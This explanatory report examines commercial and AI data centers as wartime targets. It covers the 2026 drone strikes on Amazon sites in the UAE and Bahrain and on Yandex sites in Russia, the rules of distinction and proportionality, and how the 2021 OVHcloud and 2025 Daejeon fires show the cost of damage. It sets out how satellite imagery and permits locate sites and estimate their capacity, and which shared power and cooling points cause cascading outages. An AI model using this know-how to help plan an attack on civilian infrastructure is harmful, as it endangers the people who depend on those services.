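# Data Centers as Military Targets: Physical Vulnerability, Dual-Use Status and Civilian Harm

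## What a data center is and which rules of war apply to it

A data center is a building or campus that houses networked servers and the power, cooling and communications systems that keep them running. Banks, hospitals, shops and government offices keep their records in data centers, and most of what people do online passes through one. Technology companies also use them to train and run AI systems, and armed forces increasingly rent commercial computing capacity to store and analyze the data they collect. In 2026 commercial data centers came under attack in two wars.

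On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls this the first documented deliberate attack on such facilities. Russia intensified its strikes on Ukrainian data centers from mid-September, according to a war monitor cited in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure*. *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports damage in the capital from an attack on 23 September. Ukraine hit a site of Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, on 8 October, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers*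 (2026), and two more by 11 October, according to Benson's *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (2026). Within two weeks, drones had also reached a data center of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and a server farm of the social network VKontakte, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026).

### The parts and what each needs from the others

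The computing happens in server halls, long rooms filled with rows of metal racks. Each rack holds a stack of servers, which contain central processing units (CPUs) for general work and, in AI facilities, graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Drives store the data. Switches and fiber optic cables move it in and out of the building (Rockefeller Institute of Government, 2026). Servers use about 60 percent of the electricity in a modern data center, storage about 5 percent and network equipment up to 5 percent, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*.

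Most sites buy that electricity from the local utility, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a briefing for the US Congress (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026). High-voltage lines bring the power to the area, transformers lower the voltage in steps to a level the equipment can take, and distribution units divide the supply between the racks and the cooling machinery. Some developers are building their own power plants on site. In one database of announced projects cited in the briefing, a quarter of planned capacity would rely on such plants, but only about 2 percent of the announced on-site generation was running by mid-2026.

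When the grid fails, batteries carry the load until diesel generators start. Large sites need many generators. The plans for one data center that serves the AI company Anthropic list 238, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a primer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. The primer says that running generators on that scale could use up a year's allowance under American air-pollution rules in a few hours. A government at war could waive those rules, but the generators would still need fuel deliveries.

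Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. An ordinary rack draws about 10 kilowatts, by Epoch AI's figures, while an Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs, a little over two meters tall, draws more than 100. Fans and air conditioners cannot remove heat from such a rack fast enough, so AI data centers pump liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to a loop of water, which carries it to chillers that release it outdoors. Some chillers blow outside air over their coils, while others evaporate water in a cooling tower and so need a steady water supply as well as power.

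Estimates of cooling's share of a data center's electricity use vary widely. The IEA puts it at about 7 percent at efficient hyperscale sites, the largest class, and over 30 percent at less efficient facilities that companies run for themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* gives 38 to 40 percent, which looks high for a new AI campus.

A data center can't serve its users unless all of these systems work. Without cooling, chips soon overheat. Many slow down automatically to avoid damage, but if the heat keeps building, the operator has to switch them off. Pumps and chillers also run on electricity, so a power failure stops the cooling too unless the backup supply covers it. If only the fiber links fail, the servers can keep computing, but nobody outside can reach the results.

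FOX 29's *What exactly is an AI data center?* explains that data center operators install spares so that if one power supply, cooling system or network connection fails, another can take over. These spares are suited to the failures engineers expect in peacetime. UNIDIR notes that the large cloud companies have plans for natural disasters and strong defenses against hackers, but did not design their buildings with military threats in mind.

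Because the power supply limits how many chips a site can run, the industry usually states a data center's size in megawatts. Analysts often set the threshold for "hyperscale" at 100 megawatts, which the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing* equates with the consumption of about 80,000 American households. The biggest AI campuses far exceed that. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres, and its developer planned to bring it to 1,200 megawatts.

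### Cloud, training and serving

A general cloud data center hosts websites, email, video, file storage and the databases of companies and public bodies, and its servers run mostly on CPUs. An AI data center does different work and may hold tens of thousands of GPUs or other specialized chips.

Part of that work is training, in which developers run vast amounts of text and other data through a model and adjust its weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished system, until it performs well. Ostrovsky estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that a recent training run for a leading model took around 10^26 calculations. Companies assign hundreds of thousands of GPUs to the task. The chips have to exchange results constantly, which is a reason to keep them close together with very fast links between them. Training produces a file of weights, which the developer can copy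 to another site like any other file.

The rest is serving, or inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Serving sites can be far from their users. Epoch AI calculates that a signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, whereas a model needs about ten seconds to write a thousand words, so users hardly notice the distance. Self-driving cars and time-critical military operations are possible exceptions. For such operations, armed forces try to bring computing close to the point of use, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis of the Gulf strikes.

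An outage at a training site delays a future model, while an outage at a serving site cuts people off from a system they are using that day if no other site has room for the work.

Many buildings do several of these jobs. Training and serving can run on the same chips, and an operator can switch a hall from one to the other without changing the building's exterior. Two of the Yandex sites combined everyday cloud services with AI work, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Meduza reported that the site at Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, held two of Yandex's supercomputers as well as servers for services that ordinary Russians used every day. Bills before the US Congress define AI data centers partly by their power demand, with thresholds of 20, 50 or 100 megawatts depending on the bill. The Congressional Research Service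 takes the variation as a sign that AI sites are hard to separate from traditional ones.

### Shared buildings and availability zones

Few organizations need their own data center. Many rent space in a colocation center, where a landlord provides the building, power and cooling and the customers choose the equipment. Others rent computing from a cloud provider, which owns the machines and uses software to divide them among customers. Either arrangement can result in a multi-tenant facility, where many unrelated customers share machines or halls. Colocation and hyperscale centers together held 74 percent of servers in 2023, according to a national laboratory estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service.

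Cloud providers group their data centers into regions and divide each region into availability zones. Each zone consists of one or more data centers, and providers design the zones so that a failure in one, such as a fire or power cut, leaves the others running.

Suppose a provider has three zones around a city. A clinic keeps its appointment system in the first zone and a live copy in the second. A bakery runs its online shop only in the first zone because a copy would cost extra. An army supply office rents capacity in the same building, perhaps without the bakery's owner knowing. If a fire destroys the building, the clinic's software switches to the copy and patients notice little, but the bakery's shop goes offline until its owner can rebuild it elsewhere. What happens to the army's records depends on whether the supply office paid for a copy.

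A social media management platform and the regional edition of a newspaper were among the websites that reportedly went offline after a Ukrainian drone strike on a Yandex data center in Sasovo, Russia (Antoniuk, 2026, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*).

### Two bodies of law

An attack on a data center raises questions under two separate bodies of international law. The law on the resort to force determines whether a state may use force against another state. Its main rules are in the UN Charter. Article 2(4) prohibits the threat or use of force between states, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with others, against an armed attack. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties fight.

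The second body of law binds every side equally, whoever began the war. If its protections depended on having a just cause, each government would declare its own cause just and treat the other side's civilians as lawful targets. So even if Iran had a good claim of self-defense, that would not make an Amazon data center a lawful target. Ukraine is defending itself against an invasion, but it still owes the civilians who rely on Yandex the same protections that Russia owes the customers of data centers in Kyiv. A state can also break the first body of law while obeying the second, for example by striking only military bases in a war it had no right to start.

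The law of armed conflict applies as soon as one state engages in hostilities with another, even without a declaration of war. Just Security concludes that Iran's bombardment of the UAE and Bahrain began an armed conflict with each of them, and that the law therefore covered the data center strikes. By the same reasoning, a state that bombed a foreign data center in peacetime would be bound by both bodies of law from the first strike.

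### The rules on attack

The rule of distinction allows attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. A data center can become a military objective through its use, broadly when it contributes effectively to military action and its loss would give the attacker a definite military advantage.

People often call a building with military and civilian users "dual-use". The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), an essay from a law of war center at West Point, emphasizes that the term describes the facts but has no legal status. Legally, an object is either civilian or a military objective. The essay also warns against treating a data center as one object and argues that anyone assessing it must examine each component: the building and its support systems, the servers and network equipment, and the data and applications.

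Proportionality prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries and damage that are excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The comparison depends on what commanders could foresee when they decided, so an unexpectedly bad outcome does not by itself prove a violation.

Both attackers and defenders must take precautions. An attacker must take all feasible steps to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm, for instance by checking what a building is used for or choosing another means of attack. A defender must take feasible steps to protect civilians and civilian objects under its control from the effects of attacks. For a data center, that could mean keeping military systems out of buildings that also serve hospitals and banks. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including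 military needs, so what each duty requires is open to argument.

### Treaty and custom

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets out these rules in treaty form. The UAE, Bahrain, Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States and Iran signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Israel never signed.

A treaty generally binds the states that join it only toward one another. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the protocol, so they must follow its rules as written in their war with each other. Iran is not a party, so customary international law governs its strikes in the Gulf, even though the UAE and Bahrain have joined the protocol. Customary law also governs hostilities between Iran and the United States or Israel.

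Customary law forms when states generally follow a practice because they regard it as a legal duty. It binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty on the subject. The usual evidence includes military manuals, official statements and the conduct of armed forces. For the targeting rules, Just Security relies on a study of custom by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and on the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual. The manual is significant evidence because the United States has not joined the protocol but still instructs its forces to observe distinction, proportionality and precautions. Some applications of these rules are disputed. The United States and the ICRC, for example, disagree about how to count the civilian parts of a building that is also a military objective.

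Membership in the protocol still matters for reprisals. Customary law is unsettled on whether a state may ever answer unlawful attacks by striking civilian objects, but the protocol forbids it outright. Benson reports that Kyiv describes its strikes on Yandex as retaliation for Russian attacks on similar targets. Because the protocol binds both Russia and Ukraine, retaliation cannot justify a strike by either state on a data center that is a civilian object.

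## Finding a data center and knowing what it runs

To apply these rules, an attacker needs to know where a data center is and what people use it for. The locations of large data centers are usually public. A data center's legal status depends on its use at a given moment, which is much harder to determine from outside.

### Why large sites are hard to hide

Data centers have historically averaged about 100,000 square feet, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Yandex's campus in Kaluga, southwest of Moscow, covers 1.4 million square feet, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. Stargate UAE, an AI campus that Iran has threatened, was first planned to cover ten square miles, though the project is now reportedly under review.

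The machinery outside a data center helps distinguish it from a warehouse or factory of similar size. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group compiles its public database of AI data centers, lists three features that together set these sites apart: cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation for the grid connection. Trucks and loading areas around a large building suggest a warehouse instead, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. These features vary by country. Operators in the UAE, for instance, may put substations indoors because of the heat.

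Data centers can also be found while they are being built. Developers clear the land and add buildings in stages over months or years, and anyone can follow the work in free, frequent, low-resolution images from the European satellite Sentinel-2. Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images for a large patch of freshly cleared land and found buildings there that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

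Permit applications and company reports often give details that images don't show. American developers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may give the address, the owner and the number of buildings planned. Some companies hide their involvement behind holding companies for as long as they can. Meta used one called Wildcat LLC, according to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, but Cleanview, which tracks these projects, still listed more than 500 planned sites in the United States. Other companies publish the details themselves. Crusoe, which developed the Stargate site in Abilene, gave the site's power capacity and number of GPUs in a 2024 report.

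A government at war could stop the publication of permits and forbid companies to discuss their sites, but it could not withdraw images that foreign satellites had already taken.

### Estimating capacity from images and permits

Epoch AI's researchers can't see chips from above, so they measure the equipment that removes the chips' heat. They identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and use the published specifications of hundreds of products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. They add up these estimates to work out the site's IT power, the electricity its servers, storage and network equipment can draw.

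The group counted seven cooling towers, each with two large fans, at one building in Google's Omaha data center and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the water flow stated in a permit. Its results are not always this close. The group estimates that its figure for a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For a site listed at 100 megawatts, that range would be about 70 to 140 megawatts.

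Misidentifying the cooling equipment can produce much larger errors. In their first analysis of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and reached an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They reduce this risk by comparing several kinds of evidence. For each building at Abilene, they had six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

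Epoch AI's database of data centers covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. In mid-September it covered 44 percent, across 86 sites, according to the group's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's older database of GPU clusters covered only 10 to 20 percent in early 2025, and the group's *Coverage* describes that database's record on Chinese companies as particularly poor.

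The other half of the world's capacity is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites, mostly includes those that opened in 2024 or later, and has concentrated on the United States. Many sites below 100 megawatts are missing because nobody has added them yet. Some large buildings are also difficult to measure. For example, Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, even though one such data center can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

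Researchers disagree about how useful satellite images are. In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing infrastructure, argued that the images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the images can't show indoor hardware but says they are useful for checking construction and roughly estimating capacity. It compared images of a data center in Ajman, in the UAE, and of xAI's Colossus in Memphis with what the companies had announced. The images did not always match the announcements, so analysts have reason to check announcements against images even when a company seems open about its plans.

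### From chips to megawatts

The same reasoning works in the other direction. Anyone who knows how many chips a site holds can estimate its power demand:

site power = number of chips × power per chip, including its share of the server × overhead for cooling and losses

Researchers still express the capacity of other chips in "H100-equivalents", although the H100 is no longer Nvidia's newest chip. The GPUs alone in a set of 100,000 H100s would draw about 70 megawatts, according to Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses Nvidia's data sheet to put the total for complete servers at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip.

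Network switches and other equipment outside the servers add 14 percent in Epoch AI's model, which brings the IT power to 148 megawatts. Teague and colleagues give nearly the same figure, about 150. For cooling and electrical losses at peak load, Epoch AI multiplies by 1.2 at sites run by the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 elsewhere:

100,000 × 1.3 kW × 1.14 × 1.2 ≈ 178 MW

100,000 × 1.3 kW × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 207 MW

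Yandex's Kaluga site, the largest data center in Russia, has a capacity of 63 megawatts, about a third of that. If the figure covers the whole site, Kaluga could power at most 30,000 to 35,000 H100s with nothing else running. The real number of AI chips may be far lower. Yandex's supercomputers use an older Nvidia chip, the A100, and everyday cloud services may use some of the site's power.

Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so a cluster that needs a very conspicuous site today may fit in a much more ordinary one in a few years. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of IT power, or about 1.2 kilowatts each. By the third quarter of 2028, it projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts, or about 0.44 kilowatts each. At that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 44 megawatts of IT power, and a site the size of Kaluga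 could supply more than that.

### How much could stay hidden

Most research on hidden data centers comes from people who design agreements to limit AI. Inspectors under such an agreement would have to find nearly every large cluster, because a single missed cluster might be enough to violate the agreement. An army that wants to damage an enemy's computing has an easier task, since it can strike the sites it already knows about.

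*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. This threshold comes from a single test of a program that classifies satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below. Four is a small number, but the way data centers are cooled also suggests that smaller ones are harder to identify. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A cluster of 1,000 chips can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

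Electricity records have a similar limit. Steady power use day and night distinguishes data centers from most commercial buildings, but not from cryptocurrency mines, cold stores or factories that never stop production. Researchers therefore worry that data centers could be hidden in reused industrial buildings. An old factory may already have a large grid connection and a plausible reason to use it. A data center there would still need cooling, though, and a large cooling plant might look out of place.

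Building a data center underground would hide its halls but not the excavation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers ways to detect underground construction, but warns that they may not distinguish a data center from other tunnels or bunkers. Power lines could also reveal a site, though a state might avoid them by generating electricity on site, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers already produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

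Teague and colleagues also considered whether a state could hide a data center on the seabed. Companies have run small underwater data centers in sealed capsules, which seawater cools very efficiently. The researchers conclude that a state could get enough power to 100,000 H100s under water but would struggle to maintain them. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and technicians couldn't enter a sealed capsule to replace a faulty cable. Satellites probably wouldn't detect the heat from a working site except in shallow, calm water. They would be more likely to detect its construction, which needs specialized shipyards and some of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships. The researchers consider the seabed a less likely hiding place than an underground site or a disguised industrial one.

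Sales records and witnesses can also help locate chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centers need many specialized components besides chips, so suppliers' records could expose a hidden site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds interviews with cooling technicians and hardware vendors, protection for whistleblowers and surveillance of the black market in chips. MIRI relies on this combination to answer the objection that states would cheat. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) is less optimistic about detecting research than large training runs, because research needs relatively few chips, and data centers and chips are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint.

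Estimates of how many AI chips could escape detection differ by a factor of about three. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, 15.7 million of which Epoch could trace to the companies that owned them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million untraced, or 5 percent of the total. That is a rough ceiling on the largest possible hidden cluster. For a single site whose owner is trying to hide it, they can't rule out 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to achieve.

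The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that the United States and China could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips under a joint agreement. By Epoch AI's count, the remaining 1.5 percent would be about 300,000 chips. A summary by Rodriguez and Cox puts about 99 percent of AI computing capacity in large data centers that states could declare, but it describes the same plan and so adds little independent support. Part of the difference is that Koopmanschap and Barten base their ceiling on public data, while the plan assumes that both governments can use the chipmakers' customer records. An enemy in wartime would not have that cooperation.

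How long a cluster could stay hidden is even less certain, because it depends on whether someone reveals it. The AI Futures Project estimates that a country secretly using the missing 1.5 percent would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, but this holds only while dangerous AI requires a great deal of computing. Astral Codex Ten concedes that if a university-sized cluster became enough to build dangerous AI, states could no longer make agreements that work without trust, because anyone might be hiding a few such clusters. In a war, a cluster would only have to stay hidden until the fighting ended.

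### From a location to a use

Even a well-studied site may have unknown users. Google owns the chips at Omaha, but Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user only as "speculative". Users are even harder to identify at rented sites. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from Oracle, Amazon and others, and the parties often keep secret which customer uses which building.

A cloud customer can also stop a program in one building and start it in another within minutes if a copy of the data is already there. Some developers spread a single training run over several sites. A hall used to analyze drone footage for an army looks the same from above as one used to answer students' questions.

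Iran's public case against American cloud companies illustrates the gap between finding a data center and knowing what it runs. *The Algorithm Has No Geneva Convention*, an opinion piece by Aleena Saif Ullah in Stratheia, reports that in late March 2026 Iran's military leaders declared Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centers hosting US defense work to be legitimate targets. The article traces the argument to public contracts, including a program worth up to $9 billion under which the Pentagon buys cloud services from those three companies and Oracle. On 3 April an outlet linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a video that used Google Maps images to locate Stargate UAE.

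Neither a Pentagon contract with Amazon nor a satellite picture shows that a particular building in the UAE hosts military work. Saif Ullah finds Iran's reasoning hard to refute, but she acknowledges that nobody has a way to verify whether a commercial site is hosting military work at a given moment.

Other evidence could help narrow down what a data center runs. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick use the Chinese military's procurement documents to study its demand for AI. A tender that named a building, or a delivery address for military equipment, would reveal more about a site than a general cloud contract. Technicians and former employees may know which customer occupies a hall. A separate fence and guarded entrance might suggest a sensitive tenant, although a bank could want the same protection.

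Intercepted communications could provide more current evidence. Regular traffic between a military network and a data center would suggest that the armed forces were using it, even if encryption hid the content. In a shared cloud, though, the traffic might not show which machines were handling the military's work. The provider's records could show this, but an enemy would probably need a spy or a hack to get them.

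All of this evidence goes out of date. A tender from last year or a technician's account from last month may describe a tenant who has since left. If attackers doubt whether a normally civilian building is in military use, Additional Protocol I requires them to presume that it is not.

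## What a strike destroys and how long rebuilding takes

After Iranian drones hit its data centers on 1 March 2026, Amazon posted updates on the damage every few hours. It first expected to reconnect the burning site within several hours. By the end of April it was telling customers to expect several months of repairs, and in September it announced that some of their data could not be recovered.

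### The strikes in the Gulf

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had one region in the UAE and another in Bahrain, each with three availability zones. On the afternoon of 1 March, what the company called "objects" hit a data center in one of the UAE zones and started a fire. The fire department shut off the building's power and its generators, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Amazon then had to wait for permission to restore power.

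At first, Amazon's main storage service, S3, kept working normally without the burning zone because it spreads files over several zones. The next morning Amazon reported that a second UAE zone had lost power, and S3 began to fail. Customers could no longer start new machines anywhere in the region, even in the undamaged zone, according to the company's posts as copied in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026).

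Amazon at first reported only a "localized power issue" in one zone in Bahrain. It confirmed the drone strikes nearly 36 hours after first reporting trouble in the Gulf, according to The Stack. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that drones struck two of Amazon's UAE data centers directly and that a drone that landed nearby damaged the Bahrain site. Amazon listed structural damage, interrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting.

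Amazon expected repairs to take at least a day, because crews had to fix the buildings, cooling and power systems and check that staff could work there safely. Hours later it warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

Meanwhile, engineers changed the software so that services could run without the damaged buildings. By 3 March customers in the UAE could save new files and read them back, but they had to wait for many older files until Amazon repaired the equipment that held them.

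Further attacks interrupted the repairs. On 23 March Amazon said that drone activity had disrupted its Bahrain region again, but it didn't tell Reuters whether a drone had hit the site, according to a report carried by SubTel Forum. Another strike caused a fire in Bahrain on 1 April. *Iran Strikes Leave Amazon Availability Zones "Hard Down" in Bahrain and Dubai* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes an internal memo that described zones in both places as "hard down" and gave no date for a return to normal. In the memo, Amazon told its own teams to shrink their services to the minimum so that customers could use the remaining capacity to move out.

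Bahrain lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline. Amazon announced on 30 April that repairs would take several months, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Stuck With Months of Repairs After Drone Strikes On Data Centers*, and suspended billing in both regions. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reports that cooling systems had suffered mechanical failures and that an uneasy truce made it risky to begin repairs.

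The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on 17 June, but it collapsed in July. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then claimed to have destroyed the Bahrain site with cruise missiles, according to *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (Tom's Hardware). Amazon had not confirmed this when the article appeared. The region had already been offline for about three months by then, so there could be no new outage to confirm the claim.

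### Which data Amazon lost

In separate statements on 15 September, Amazon said it could not restore resources and data "hosted exclusively" in one UAE zone, mec1-az2, or anything hosted exclusively in its Bahrain region. Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* reproduces both statements, and Markovic (2026) describes the losses the same way in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*.

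| Location | Condition in early March | Amazon's statement of 15 September |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, mec1-az2 | Fire and loss of power | Data held only here is beyond recovery |
| UAE, mec1-az3 | Badly impaired | Recovery continues |
| UAE, mec1-az1 | Working, with some indirect problems | Recovery continues |
| Bahrain, mes1-az2 | Loss of power after a nearby strike | Data held only in the Bahrain region is beyond recovery |
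| Bahrain, other two zones | Working; one failed in April | Same as above |

Other reports describe the losses differently, mostly because they don't distinguish between regions, zones and buildings. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) reports that Amazon could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE. This fits the statements if "site" means availability zone, but a zone can contain several data centers. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) describes the whole Bahrain region as a single facility.

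The Council on Foreign Relations places the loss at two of the three facilities damaged in March, which leaves out the second Bahrain zone. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) overstates the loss by applying Amazon's sentence about damage across "multiple Availability Zones" in Bahrain to the UAE as well. Two UAE zones suffered serious damage in March, but Amazon has declared only one of them a permanent loss.

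Amazon does not explain why its September statement lists the zone mec1-az1 as affected, when that zone was working normally in early March. Later strikes may have damaged it, or it may have depended on equipment in the other two zones. Amazon's statements also omit the amount of data lost and the number of customers who lost it. According to Amazon, most customers had restarted their systems in other regions, from backups or from data they could still reach.

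Amazon began advising customers in Bahrain to move their data elsewhere when the first zone failed in March, and most had done so by the time the second failed a few weeks later, in April. A company that ignored the advice could have lost data that was still intact in March.

Amazon said it was replacing equipment in the UAE and would give an update "in the coming months". For Bahrain, it promised only more news in early 2027. Sentivel still listed major outages in both regions in mid-November.

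### Why the loss exceeds the area hit

A blast or fire may reach only a few rooms, but those rooms often share a power supply with the rest of the building. Firefighters need the electricity off before they can safely spray water around high-voltage equipment, so they may shut down halls that the fire never reached. Backup generators can't help, because they would make the same circuits live again.

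Data halls share chillers, pumps and pipes, so damage to the cooling plant can force operators to switch off undamaged servers. Water from burst pipes and fire hoses runs down through the floors and can ruin servers several stories below the fire. Smoke spreads through air ducts and cable openings. Burning cable insulation can release acidic gases, which settle on circuit boards and corrode them over the following days or weeks. A server that still switches on after a fire may therefore fail later, so technicians have to clean and test it before it is used again.

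The site in Bahrain lost power even though the drone landed outside. Shock waves can crack pipes, loosen connections and damage outdoor equipment without bringing down a wall.

Software dependencies can extend the disruption to undamaged sites. The third UAE zone had power, but customers couldn't start new machines there because the software for starting them depended on the damaged zones. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) concludes that standard cloud redundancy failed because the strikes damaged several sites at once.

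Losing two zones can destroy data that would survive the loss of one. Suppose a file consists of two numbers, 7 and 5. A storage service puts the 7 in one zone, the 5 in another and their sum, 12, in a third. If one zone burns down, the software can work out the missing number from the other two, but if two burn down, the one remaining number isn't enough to recover the file. Real services use more elaborate codes, but Amazon likewise designed S3 to survive the complete loss of one zone.

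This may explain why Amazon is still trying to recover shared data in the UAE. If it can repair the second damaged zone, the pieces of files stored there and in the third zone may be enough to rebuild files that were spread across the region. Amazon said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand.

If a strike destroys the only zone where a customer stored its data, replacing the building and servers will not restore that data.

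### Two fires in peacetime

Two accidental fires show how much damage a data center can suffer, and how long repairs can take, without an attack. In both cases, repair crews could work safely, with normal supplies and no risk of a strike.

The first fire broke out just after midnight on 10 March 2021 at the Strasbourg campus of OVHcloud, a French cloud company. The campus had four data centers. The fire destroyed one and burned four of the twelve rooms in another. The other two did not burn, but they went offline because the company had to cut the power to the whole campus. The local fire service later reported that cutting the power took about three hours. Netcraft, a company that monitors the internet, counted 3.6 million websites offline.

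Some customers lost everything they had stored there. The makers of the online game Rust reported the total loss of 25 servers and could not restore players' progress. Other customers had paid for backups that turned out to be in the building that burned. In 2023 a French commercial court ordered OVHcloud to compensate one of them.

OVHcloud hoped to restart the surviving buildings within about ten days. On 19 March, batteries in the partly burned data center began to smoke, and the company cut the power again. It then abandoned plans to reopen that building and moved the usable servers elsewhere, cleaning and checking each one. Some customers whose servers had not burned still waited weeks for them.

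The other fire began on 26 September 2025 in a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries. Firefighters took about 22 hours to put it out. The fire directly damaged 96 government systems, and officials shut down another 551 because the cooling had failed and the servers might overheat. The government, whose records of what the center ran were partly stored there, first counted 647 systems in all and later raised the total to 709.

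The worst loss was G-Drive, an online storage service where civil servants kept their working files. It held 858 terabytes and had no backup at another site. Officials said it was too large to back up in the usual way, although 858 terabytes is a modest amount for a commercial cloud company.

Essential systems came back within days or weeks, but the last of the 709 systems did not return until the end of December, about three months after the fire. South Korea was at peace, it is a rich country with a large electronics industry, and the building was still standing, so three months looks like an optimistic estimate for fully restoring a comparable site in a war.

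### What has to be replaced

Most of the cost of an AI data center is its computing equipment. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data center cost $50 billion to $60 billion, of which Nvidia's products accounted for about $35 billion. That share, 58 to 70 percent of the total, includes network equipment and complete systems as well as chips. At the same rates, a 100-megawatt site would cost $5 billion to $6 billion, including about $3.5 billion for Nvidia's equipment.

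These figures don't apply to Amazon's Gulf sites, because AI chips make up a smaller share of the value of a general cloud data center. They also don't apply to an unfinished building, because an operator normally installs the most expensive equipment last. Sberbank's data center was still under construction when Ukraine hit it in October, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A strike at that stage may destroy little of the eventual value, but it can still delay the opening by months.

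Some cheaper parts can take longer to replace than the most expensive ones. Large power transformers cost a few million dollars each, a tiny fraction of the price of the chips they supply. Manufacturers build many of them to order and have long backlogs. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait in the United States at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, in the second quarter of 2025, and at 144 weeks for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid. Switchgear, the breakers and switches that control circuits and isolate faults, can also take a year or more.

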